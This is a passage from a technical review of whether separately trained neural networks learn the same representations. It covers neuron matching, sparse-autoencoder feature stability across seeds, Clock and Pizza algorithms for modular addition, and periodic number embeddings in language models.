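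If this is right, untrained networks should agree much less on inputs that have no surface resemblance. Cárdenas Piepereit chose pairs of concepts related in meaning but not in spelling, and the trained models agreed more on neighbours than the untrained ones did. The two studies differ in many other ways, so this is only a plausible way to reconcile them.

The figure of 0.612 is unstable. Usama and Chang's trained models score above 0.8 in both difficulty groups and 0.944 in the middle layers, which is higher than the untrained average. Whether trained or untrained models score higher evidently depends on which layers and problems the comparison includes.

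So the untrained baseline undermines high raw CKA as evidence that networks have learned the same thing, but it doesn't show that they have learned different things. Comparing trained with untrained language models would be more informative, because similarity that comes from the architecture should appear there too. In Bansal and colleagues' vision networks, such similarity was largely absent. CKA between a trained and an untrained network followed the same trend as stitching, with the poorest match in the deeper layers, where separately trained networks could still be joined with little loss.

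## Whether individual neurons and features recur

Stitching and most similarity scores ignore rotations of a layer, so they can't show that any single neuron in one network has a counterpart in another. Olah and colleagues' universality claim concerns individual features, so testing it means looking for each feature's counterpart separately.

### Pairing neurons by correlation

To find counterparts, researchers run the same inputs through both networks and record the activity of every neuron. The correlation between neuron i in network A and neuron j in network B is

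ρ_ij = E[(a_i − μ_i)(b_j − μ_j)] / (σ_i σ_j),

where a_i and b_j are the two activities, E is the average over inputs, and μ and σ are each neuron's mean and standard deviation. The best partner for neuron i is the j with the highest correlation. Reordering a layer or rescaling its neurons doesn't affect the result.

*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) applied this to four networks that differed only in their starting weights. All four had a design close to AlexNet's and classified ImageNet photographs with 58.7–58.8% accuracy. The table shows how many neurons in one network had a counterpart with a correlation above 0.5 in the same layer of another.

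| Convolutional layer | Neurons | With a counterpart above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 83% |
| 2 | 256 | 63% |
| 3 | 384 | 37% |
| 4 | 384 | 8% |
| 5 | 256 | 25% |

A correlation of 0.5 is a lenient standard, since one neuron then accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the other. Many first-layer neurons had correlations close to 1. Seven of the eight best first-layer pairs stayed the same when correlation was replaced with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships.

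A neuron that matches no single neuron in another network may still correspond to several of them together. Li and colleagues give the example of one network that uses six neurons to represent faces and another that uses five. If neurons are matched one to one, the sixth is paired with an unrelated neuron, even though both groups could represent the same range of faces.

To look for such groups, Li and colleagues trained a linear map to predict each neuron in one network from the neurons in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the map's weights to zero. The map used an average of 4.7 neurons to predict each neuron in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly in the second layer and somewhat more in the first. This means that many neurons in these two layers that lacked a close partner corresponded to a small group of neurons in the other network.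 In the three deeper layers, the map predicted poorly even without the penalty. Li and colleagues couldn't fully explain this and said that the way they trained the map might be the cause.

### Why a stricter test found almost nothing

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, replaced these separate methods with one definition that covers single neurons and groups. They write each neuron's activity over all the inputs as one long vector z. A group X in one network matches a group Y in the other if weighted sums of Y's vectors come close to every vector in X, and the other way round:

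dist(z_x, span of Y) ≤ ε|z_x| for every x in X,
dist(z_y, span of X) ≤ ε|z_y| for every y in Y.

The largest match is easy to compute. One starts with both complete layers, deletes any neuron that the other layer's remaining neurons can't reproduce to within ε, and repeats until there are no more to delete. The share of neurons left measures how similar the layers are.

Wang and colleagues used VGG networks and ResNets, with five seeds for each comparison. Similarity was very low in most convolutional layers and almost zero in the deep networks. It was sometimes high in layers near the output, but two accurate classifiers must agree there anyway. Even where similarity was high, there were very few matches between small groups of neurons.

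They had expected more agreement, and their strict standard explains part of the gap. With ε = 0.3, for example, the other network has to account for 91% of a neuron's squared length (1 − 0.3²), compared with the 25% of variance implied by Li and colleagues' cut-off. Each deletion also leaves fewer neurons to reproduce the rest, which can lead to further deletions. But the method is lenient in letting a neuron draw on the whole opposite layer, so a score near zero does show that much of the activity is specific to one network.

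That activity may matter little for the task, since Bansal and colleagues later stitched together networks from different seeds with little loss of accuracy. Wang and colleagues left open whether their networks had learned different things or whether subspace matching was a poor measure of similarity.

### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) later looked for matching neurons in language models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, they compared five GPT-2 models with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. They chose these favourable conditions to get a rough upper limit on how much agreement to expect between models that differ more.

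They correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other four over 100 million tokens of text. With tens of thousands of candidates, some partner will correlate fairly well by luck, so they also measured how well each neuron correlated with randomly rotated versions of the other models' layers. If single neurons had no special role, the rotated layers would supply equally good partners. The *excess correlation* of neuron i is

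excess_i = average over the other models of (best ρ with a real neuron − best ρ after rotation).

Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron *universal* if its excess correlation is above 0.5, though they say no principled threshold exists. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was 1.3% in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. The Pythia figure may be too high if those models belong to the batch that Tang and colleagues found to share starting weights.

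Universal neurons are usually inactive but occasionally activate very strongly, as one would expect of neurons that each detect one specific thing. Most have a clear interpretation. Some respond to a particular letter, one to a comma just before the current token, and another to medical text. Others are easier to identify by their effects. One makes the model less likely to write numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Some make the model's next-token prediction more or less certain, and a few effectively switch off an attention head.

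Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 small models through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% a quarter of the way through to 5.7% at three quarters. The later figure would be 11.3% if the threshold for counting a neuron as universal were 0.4, and 2.4% if it were 0.6, so the choice of threshold changes the share more than that half of training did. These shares aren't directly comparable with Gurnee and colleagues' 4.2%, because Nandan and colleagues compared two models at a time instead of averaging over four. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint still were at the next.

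When Nandan and colleagues switched off the universal neurons, the model's predictions changed substantially, but switching off all the others reportedly changed them very little. If so, GPT-2 small could lose about 94% of its neurons and work almost as before, which is surprising enough to need replication. The effect was far larger in the first layer than in deeper ones, so a few early neurons may be responsible for much of it.

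### Rosetta neurons

Neurons can also recur across networks with different designs and purposes. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) used 1,600 generated images to match neurons in an image-generating network with neurons in several other vision networks. It counted a pair as a match only if each neuron was among the other's five nearest neighbours. The neurons with counterparts in every network responded to things like edges and faces. They also helped make the generator reproduce given pictures, including sketches and cartoons.

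Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, counted such neurons in much larger networks. They paired models of similar size from different families, including Pythia, OPT, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 for language, and kept only neurons that were each other's single best match. The language models ranged from roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. In every comparison, the number of matches R grew with the number of neurons N roughly as

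R = cNᵅ, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7.

Larger models therefore share more neurons, but these make up a smaller fraction of the total. With α = 0.6, increasing the number of neurons from 40,000 to 2 million, about the range studied, gives ten times as many matches but cuts their share to about a fifth. Vision models gave exponents in the same range. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend, so the growth doesn't come simply from having more neurons to choose from.

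Dravid and colleagues explain the exponent by competition between features for a limited number of neurons. Suppose the r-th most important feature has importance w_r, proportional to r^(−β) with β > 1, and let s_r measure how cleanly a single neuron represents it. The network has a total budget for clean representation that is proportional to N, and it gains less and less from making an already clean feature cleaner:

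maximise Σ w_r log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN.

At the best allocation, slightly increasing s_r brings the same gain, w_r/(1 + s_r), for every feature with s_r > 0. This gives 1 + s_r = (r₀/r)^β up to a cut-off r₀, and s_r = 0 beyond it. The sum of the s_r grows like r₀^β, so r₀ grows like N^(1/β). An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to β ≈ 1.7. Each network then mixes the features beyond the cut-off in its own way, so the neurons that carry them have no counterparts in other networks.

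The model also predicts that matching neurons become more selective as networks grow, while the rest keep responding to a mix of things. Dravid and colleagues found this in both language and vision models, though by indirect measures. In larger Pythia models, the matching neurons specialised more in code and mathematics, although all the models had trained on the same mixture of text. One such neuron picked out JavaScript functions from a collection in several programming languages with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Another neuron that responded to JavaScript but had no counterpart scored 0.09.

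That is a single example, but it shows how specific a recurring neuron can be. The model's fit is weaker evidence about convergence, because the model assumes that all the networks have the same features. If that assumption is true, the model explains why few neurons match, but it doesn't show that the assumption is true.

### Dictionaries with seeds of their own

If most neurons mix several features, matching neurons will miss most of the common features. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to separate them. For an activity vector h from one layer, a sparse autoencoder computes

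z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The list z has far more entries than h, but the function σ sets nearly all of them to zero. The common TopK design, for example, might keep the 64 largest out of 16,384. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the layer's activity, and ĥ adds up the directions whose entries in z aren't zero. Training adjusts the weights until ĥ is close to h across many inputs. Researchers then treat each entry of z, together with its direction, as a feature, and try to interpret it from the texts that activate it.

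The autoencoder's training also starts from random weights. If two language models yield different dictionaries, the language models may differ, or the autoencoders may have learned different descriptions of similar activity.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, isolated the second cause by changing only the autoencoder's seed. They matched the features of two dictionaries one to one so that the pairs were as similar as possible, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Few such pairs would arise by chance, because the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given feature in 768 dimensions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15.

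For Pythia-160M, two dictionaries of 32,768 features shared 42% of their features. For a layer of Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared 30%. Even with more seeds, about 35% of the features in a Pythia dictionary had no counterpart in any of eight others. Many unmatched features still made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the closest feature in the other dictionary responded to fragments inside longer words.

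Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activity, but not a list of the features that a network "truly" uses. How much two dictionaries overlap depends heavily on how they are built. The overlap was larger with smaller dictionaries, longer training, and the older ReLU design, which limits activity with a penalty instead of a fixed quota. Earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 found more than 90% of features in common.

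In Jedryszek and Crook (2026), *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, the overlap started much lower, with fewer than 2% of features meeting the strict standard across three seeds on Pythia-70M, a smaller language model. Penalising large weights in the autoencoder raised this to about 35% of the features still in use, but it also disabled most of the dictionary, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 features in one case. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller dictionary without the penalty would have worked about as well, but they didn't test this. The language model was the same throughout, so the rise reflects only a change in the autoencoder.

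### The same plane with different axes

When a feature fails to reappear, the new dictionary may still be able to represent it by combining other features. Suppose some part of a layer's activity lies in a plane, spread evenly in all directions. One autoencoder could learn three features in that plane, pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°. Every point in the plane is a sum of positive amounts of at most two of them. An autoencoder trained from another seed could learn features at 60°, 180° and 300°, which cover the plane equally well.

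Take the point (1, 0). The first dictionary represents it as one unit of its 0° feature. The second uses one unit each of its 60° and 300° features:

(0.5, 0.87) + (0.5, −0.87) = (1, 0).

The nearest features in the two dictionaries are 60° apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.5. The 0.7 standard would therefore report that the dictionaries have no features in common, although they describe the same plane. (The example leaves aside how well a real encoder could compute these amounts.)

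Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, present evidence that something similar happens in language models. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear under another seed. They matched features by decoder direction alone and allowed several features to match the same one. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. About half were *stable*, reappearing at least 95% of the time, and about 10% were *unstable*, reappearing at most 5% of the time.

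Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much stable and unstable features matter by removing randomly chosen features of each kind and feeding the resulting ĥ back into GPT-2 in place of the original activity. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active less often, but removing the stable features still damaged both the reconstruction of the activity and the model's predictions far more. Typical unstable features respond to spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor", while typical stable ones respond to phrases such as "so as to" or to words with related meanings.

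Although unstable features rarely reappeared individually, they occupied much the same region each time. The main directions among one dictionary's unstable features captured another dictionary's almost as well as its own. But this region is much larger than a plane. By the paper's measure, it has roughly 450 to 500 effective dimensions out of 768, compared with about 620 for the stable features. The plane shows how features could change while the region stays the same, but it makes the region look much more specific than it is.

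Gerasimov and colleagues also tested the idea on artificial data whose true features they knew. They placed 80 features freely in 32 dimensions and confined another 20 to a plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The autoencoders had failed to identify the 20 true features there, so an unstable feature doesn't show that the network lacks definite features in that region. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that all instability in real models arises this way.

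### Comparing dictionaries from different networks

Most of the stable structure comes from the language model's training. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. An automatic system still produced convincing descriptions of many features from the random network, so a plausible description is weak evidence that a feature is real.

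This control involves only one network at a time. Decoder directions from different networks can't be compared directly because their axes are unrelated, so features have to be matched by correlating their activity on the same text, as with neurons. The result then depends on both the networks and the autoencoders. If two autoencoders trained on one network share 42% of their features, two exact copies of that network would also score only 42%. A score of 40% between different networks would then be close to the maximum, but it would point to large differences if the same-network score were 90%. Both scores have to use the same matching rule and kind of autoencoder.

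Some studies have compared dictionaries across models. Nandan and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Lan and colleagues that found significant agreement between the features of different large language models, and Gerasimov and colleagues cite a paper that matched features across architectures. Without a same-network benchmark, such agreement doesn't show how far the networks differ. Accidentally using the same seed can also inflate agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had started every autoencoder in its Gemma Scope collection from the same seed, and they suspect this helped another team match features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2.

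A universal sparse autoencoder learns one dictionary of features for several networks, with a separate encoder and decoder for each, so researchers do not have to match features across separate dictionaries. They can then measure how much of each network's activity the shared features reconstruct. The features found can still depend on the random seed used to train the dictionary, so a feature that seems to belong to only one network might turn out to be shared in another run.

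Pooling features from many autoencoders could reduce this problem. Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from many autoencoders trained on one network, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed GPT-2's activity about as well as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable features. Applying the same procedure to each of two language models before comparing them would remove much of the variation that comes from the autoencoders.

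## Whether networks learn the same algorithm

The 2020 universality claim covered circuits as well as features. Circuits are hard to identify in a large model, so researchers have tested the claim mostly on small arithmetic tasks, where they can hope to work out everything a network does. The most common is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12).

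### Adding angles or averaging points

Put each hour a on a circle of radius 1, at an angle of 30a degrees clockwise from the top. Its coordinates, measured upwards and to the right, are

E_a = (cos 30a°, sin 30a°).

Hour 8 is at 240°, so E₈ = (−0.5, −0.87). Hour 6 is at 180°, so E₆ = (−1, 0).

The *Clock* algorithm adds the angles. Here 240° + 180° = 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, and 60° is hour 2. A network that holds coordinates instead of angles can get the same result from two school identities:

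cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

These give (0.5, 0.87), the position of hour 2. The network then scores each hour c by cos(30° × (a + b − c)). Hour 2 scores 1, and hours 1 and 3 each score 0.87.

The identities multiply one input by the other. A ReLU layer isn't suited to that, but attention is, because it multiplies what it reads from a position by a weight that depends on the input.

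The *Pizza* algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points, m = (E_a + E_b)/2, which needs no such multiplication. For 8 and 6, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), which lies in the direction of hour 7, at 0.87 of the distance from the centre to the rim. Doubling 7 gives 14, which is 2 on a clock, the correct answer. The sum 1 + 1 also makes 2, and its midpoint is at hour 1. The midpoints of all pairs that make 2 lie on the line through 1 and 7, so each answer has its own pair of opposite slices.

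What remains is to double the midpoint's angle. A ReLU layer can do this approximately with absolute values, since |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z), and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. If m = (x, y), one version computes

α = |x| − |y|,  β = (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2.

For 8 + 6, α is 0.32 and β is 0.61. The point (0.32, 0.61) is at 63°, close to the 60° of hour 2. Scoring each hour c by α cos 30c° + β sin 30c° gives hour 2 the highest score, 0.69, followed by hour 3 at 0.61 and hour 1 at 0.58.

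One can tell the algorithms apart without opening the network, by looking at its scores for the right answer. The Clock's score is always the same. The Pizza's score carries an extra factor, the distance of the midpoint from the centre:

score ≈ |cos 15(a − b)°| · cos 30(a + b − c)°.

On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 1, 8 + 6, 3 + 11 and 4 + 10 all equal 2, but their extra factors are 1, 0.87, 0.5 and 0 respectively. The last factor is 0 because hours 4 and 10 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the dial, which has no direction to double.

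### Clocks, pizzas and neither

In early 2023, Nanda and colleagues found the Clock algorithm in a small Transformer. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) then showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a modest change to the architecture produces a different algorithm. They trained one-layer Transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with attention fixed to weight both numbers equally.

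Two measures help distinguish the Pizza algorithm from the Clock. *Distance irrelevance* is the spread of the right answers' scores among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by the spread over all pairs. It is near 0 if the score depends only on the difference, as in the Pizza. *Gradient symmetricity* compares how the score responds to small changes in each of the two input embeddings, E_a and E_b. In the Pizza, the score depends only on E_a + E_b, so the two responses are identical. In the Clock, the response to a change in either embedding depends on the other input, so the two responses can differ.

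| Network | Distance irrelevance | Gradient symmetricity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 0.85 | 33% |
| Constant attention | 0.17 | 99% |

Zhong and colleagues then mixed the two kinds of attention in a proportion α, from 0 (constant) to 1 (ordinary), and trained many networks at random values of α. Networks below a certain α mostly used the Pizza algorithm, and networks above it mostly used the Clock. The threshold was higher in wider networks, which they explain by saying that stronger attention makes multiplication easier, while wider layers make absolute values easier to compute. The switch was sharp, though they think some networks near the threshold run the Clock on part of their representation and the Pizza on the rest.

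These networks also hold several copies of an algorithm at once. Each number has a position on several circles, and each circle steps through the 59 numbers by a different amount. A copy of the Pizza algorithm fails on pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite on its circle, but those pairs are usually not opposite on another. In the constant-attention network, keeping only one circle gave 32.8% accuracy and keeping three gave 91.4%. Three other circles worked best on the pairs that the main ones did badly on, and with all six, accuracy was 100%.

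The division into two algorithms covers only a minority of the networks. In a strict test for circular embeddings, 34% of the one-layer Transformers passed, as did 6–12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the other networks had arranged the numbers along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for later study.

### Two readings of the same shuffles

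Researchers can also disagree about what a single kind of network is doing. Clock addition is one example of what mathematicians call a *group*, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The 120 ways to rearrange five cards form another. A network trained on this second group receives two shuffles and must name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve all such tasks in one way. Mathematicians can represent each member a of a group by a matrix ρ(a), chosen so that multiplying matrices matches combining operations. On their account, the network does the following:

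1. It looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for the two inputs.
2. It multiplies them to get ρ(ab).
3. It multiplies the result by the inverse matrix of each candidate c and adds up the diagonal entries. The total is greatest when c is the right answer.

The Clock is a special case. If the matrices are rotations of a plane, the diagonal entries add up to 2 cos 30(a + b − c)°, which is twice the Clock's score.

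Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the same set-up for shuffles of five and six cards and found no matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case in which the matrices are single numbers. Their networks seem to use a collection of simpler tests. One such test is whether the card that starts in place 5 ends in place 1. It does if the first shuffle moves the card to some place and the second shuffle moves whatever is in that place to place 1. A neuron can check this by adding two numbers:

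| Place after the first shuffle, or place from which the second shuffle fills place 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the first shuffle | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Contribution of the second shuffle | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The sum is zero exactly when the places match. If the first shuffle moves the card to place 2 and the second fills place 1 from place 2, the sum is −2 + 2 = 0. If the second fills place 1 from place 4 instead, the sum is −4. The ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to distinguish those cases from matches. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of starting and finishing places, are enough to identify any shuffle. The shuffles that move a card from a given starting place to a given finishing place form a *coset*, hence the name *coset circuit*.

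If the network only needs to detect whether each sum is zero, as this account claims, replacing the ReLU with an absolute value should help, even though the network wasn't trained with one. Across 128 networks, the replacement kept accuracy at 100% and cut the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Reversing the signs of both contributions changed nothing, as expected, but reversing only one reduced accuracy to zero. The matrix account doesn't predict the gain from absolute values.

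Stander and colleagues argue that most of the earlier evidence fits both accounts. The scores follow the pattern that matrix multiplication would give, but counting the cosets that two shuffles share gives much the same pattern. Their interventions favor the coset account for these networks. The choice of account also affects which networks count as alike. Circuits built on the same set of cosets lined up with different matrix representations in different runs, so the matrix account would treat them as different even though they behave identically.

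### One abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, try to give a single description that covers all these findings. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Since 12 is 3 × 4, and 3 and 4 have no common divisor greater than 1, the remainders after dividing an hour by 3 and by 4 are enough to identify it. For 8 + 6, both remainders are 2. The hours 2, 5, 8 and 11 leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and the hours 2, 6 and 10 leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the answer is 2, the only hour in both lists.

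This can't work exactly for 59, which is prime, but a wave can pick out an approximate version of such a list. Suppose a neuron's response to hour c is cos 150(c − 2)°, which peaks at the answer, 2, and completes five cycles over the 12 hours. The response is positive for 4, 9, 2, 7 and 12, which are neighbours when counting in steps of five. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an *approximate coset*. A slower neuron with response cos 30(c − 2)° is positive for 12, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Adding the two responses gives 2 for the right answer and at most 1 for any other hour. The slow wave alone gives 1 for the right answer and up to 0.87 for other hours.

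Their algorithm, the *approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem*, is to take a few random frequencies, build neurons that pick out approximate cosets around the answer, and add up the results. They prove that few frequencies are enough. With n numbers and m random frequencies, the right answer has a score of m. It leads every other answer by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

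A 90% chance of a lead of more than a tenth of the top score requires 5 frequencies for n = 59 and only 7 for n = 590. In trained Clock, Pizza and plain feed-forward networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of n.

McCracken and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a network of links, which remains the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the waiting items in a queue or a linked list. Any two programs are the same at a high enough level, if only because both "compute the answer", so a shared description has to rule something out to count as a real discovery rather than a vaguer description. This one rules out a lookup table and any method that carries digits, and it predicts how many frequencies to expect. In most of the settings they tried, the researchers could also replace first-layer neurons with fitted waves without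 losing accuracy.

It also has exceptions and gaps. Feed-forward networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn all the available frequencies, about n/2. Adding a layer or a trainable embedding reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why. They also count the card-shuffling circuits as instances of the same scheme, but this is largely because their definition of approximate cosets includes exact ones. They have not tested the many groups that lie between clock addition and shuffling.

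The description also doesn't distinguish a Pizza from a Clock, which might matter to a user. A Pizza on a single circle fails when the two numbers being added are opposite each other on the circle, but a Clock doesn't. Someone who knows only that a network uses approximate cosets therefore can't predict which sums it will get wrong after damage to its other circles.

### A disc and a doughnut

In a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, an overlapping team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim that doesn't depend on a coarse description. They argue that the Clock doesn't occur in practice, and that the networks credited with it have the same internal representation as the Pizza networks.

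They start from the sum that a first-layer neuron receives before its ReLU. With A and B for the angles of the two inputs, this is close to

cos(A + φ) + cos(B + φ′),

where φ and φ′ are phases fixed by training. If φ = φ′, the sum equals

cos φ (cos A + cos B) − sin φ (sin A + sin B),

so it depends only on the midpoint of the two points, which can lie anywhere in a disc. If the phases are unrelated, the neurons together preserve the positions of both inputs separately. Two independent circles form the surface of a doughnut, or *torus*.

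In hundreds of trained networks, the phases mostly matched under both ordinary and constant attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also downloaded Zhong and colleagues' published Clock and Pizza networks. In the group of neurons they examined in each, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and both networks showed the disc. This is good evidence that the two are more alike than their names suggest. They may not be identical, though, since their outputs differ greatly in distance irrelevance (0.17 against 0.85), and networks that share a disc at one layer could still treat it differently elsewhere.

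Networks that receive the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, did differ from the others by forming the torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues fit this into a universal picture by noting that adding the two circles' coordinates flattens the torus into the disc. But flattening loses information. On a clock face, 4 + 10 and 5 + 11 have different answers, 2 and 4, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so they share a point on the disc while occupying different points on the torus. The architecture therefore still determines whether the first layer can tell such pairs apart, even if all these networks use waves on circles.

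At that level, networks do seem to learn the same algorithm, at least if they have circular embeddings. At a finer level of detail, the random seed can change which frequencies a network uses, and the way the two inputs enter the network determines whether its representation forms a disc or a torus.

### Numbers in ordinary text

Language models learn about numbers from prose, prices and dates, not from being trained on modular sums. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked in *Convergent Evolution* whether different models still learn the same representation of numbers. They took the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, each a single token in the Llama 3 vocabulary, and measured how strongly the embeddings repeat at each period.

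Every system had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, including Transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, recent recurrent models such as Mamba, and word embeddings from the 2010s. Even a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text has them, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

The spikes look like evidence that a model represents last digits or whether a number is even. To check, Fu and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads an embedding and predicts the number's remainder after division by T. They scored it with Cohen's κ, which subtracts the accuracy of guessing:

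κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

For T = 10, an accuracy of 87% gives a κ of about 85%. Four kinds of network were trained on the same 10 billion tokens of web text, including Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent network, and the LSTM, a recurrent design from 1997.

| Network | κ for remainder by 2 | κ for remainder by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96% | 85% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95% | 78% |
| LSTM | about 0 | about 0 |
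| LSTM with residual connections | 85% | 39% |

The ordinary LSTM had a larger spike at period 10 than the Transformer, yet the probe could decode nothing from it. Making the LSTM shallower didn't help, but adding residual connections, which let information bypass a layer, recovered much of the structure. The failure therefore comes from a specific part of the design rather than recurrence in general.

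The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, had a smaller effect. On remainders after division by 10, the Transformer scored 85% with an optimiser called Muon and 72% with the more common AdamW. Gated DeltaNet also did better with Muon (78% against 70%), while Mamba-2, another recurrent design, did slightly better with AdamW (80% against 77%).

### Why a spike can mislead

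Fu and colleagues prove that periodicity is necessary, but not sufficient, for a linear probe to read the remainder. Let Φ_T be the total strength of the embeddings' pattern at period T and its harmonics (the waves that fit a whole number of times into that period). If Φ_T is zero, the average embedding is the same for every remainder, and a linear probe like theirs can do no better than chance. But however large Φ_T is, there are embeddings for which even the best linear probe does at most slightly better than chance.

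Their proof builds a one-dimensional embedding from the remainder and the number of whole multiples of T:

e(n) = A · (n mod T) + B · ⌊n/T⌋.

With T = 10, A = 1 and B = 10, this is n, the ordinary number line. Numbers that end in 7 are on average larger by 1 than numbers that end in 6, so Φ₁₀ isn't zero. But a linear classifier can cut the line into at most ten stretches, and every long stretch contains all ten last digits, so its accuracy on 1,000 numbers can't exceed 10.9%.

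A noisy example is closer to what happened in the LSTM, because the number line has some strength at period 10 but no visible spike there. Suppose the embedding is cos(2πn/10) plus random noise with a standard deviation of 5. The Fourier transform pools all 1,000 numbers, which makes the power at period 10 about ten times the background. A probe has to classify each number separately, and a signal between −1 and 1 is too small to detect against that much noise. In the LSTM, numbers with the same last digit varied much more in some directions than in others, and this variation swamped the periodic signal.

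This weakens any argument that networks share an algorithm based only on their periodic embeddings. Even a remainder that can be read from the embeddings is only a possible part of the algorithm, since later layers may not use it.

### What the training text contributes

Fu and colleagues then damaged the training data in controlled ways and retrained the Transformer. The spikes still appeared after every change, but some changes made the remainders unreadable.

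| Change to the training | κ for remainder by 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| At most 8 numbers can interact | 77% |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72% |
| At most 2 numbers can interact | 53% |
| No two numbers can interact | 45% |
| Text cut into windows of 2 tokens | 41% |
| Numbers replaced by a run of numbers from other documents | 29% |
| Each number redrawn at random, with overall frequencies unchanged | about 0 |

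So the frequencies of numbers are enough to produce the spikes. Readable remainders also depend on the words around a number, other numbers nearby and longer context, and none of these accounts for the whole effect. When Fu and colleagues later trained two of these models on long addition, the undamaged one learned much faster than the one with randomly redrawn numbers. This is consistent with remainders being useful for addition, but random redrawing also destroys everything else a model could learn about particular numbers.

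Networks trained on addition alone also learned the same structure, but only with some ways of splitting numbers into tokens, which is the job of the *tokeniser*. If it cuts long numbers into blocks of three digits, each block of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, apart from any carry. Networks that learned nine-digit addition this way developed the same spikes under both optimisers, and probes recovered the remainders by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When sums were below 1,000, each number was a single token and no modular step was needed. In this small sample, the representation then clearly depended on the optimiser and the seed, and the probes stayed near chance. With AdamW, the network from one of the two seeds learned to add new pairs and the other never did.

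The number base matters too. In networks trained on base-15 addition, probes could recover the remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, which can't be split into smaller factors with no common divisor other than 1, the spikes fell at arbitrary periods and the probes failed.

### Transformers and state-space models

Mamba is a *state-space model*, a type of network that compresses the text it has processed into a fixed-size state instead of attending directly to earlier tokens. If state-space models use the same circuits as Transformers, architecture matters less than one would expect.

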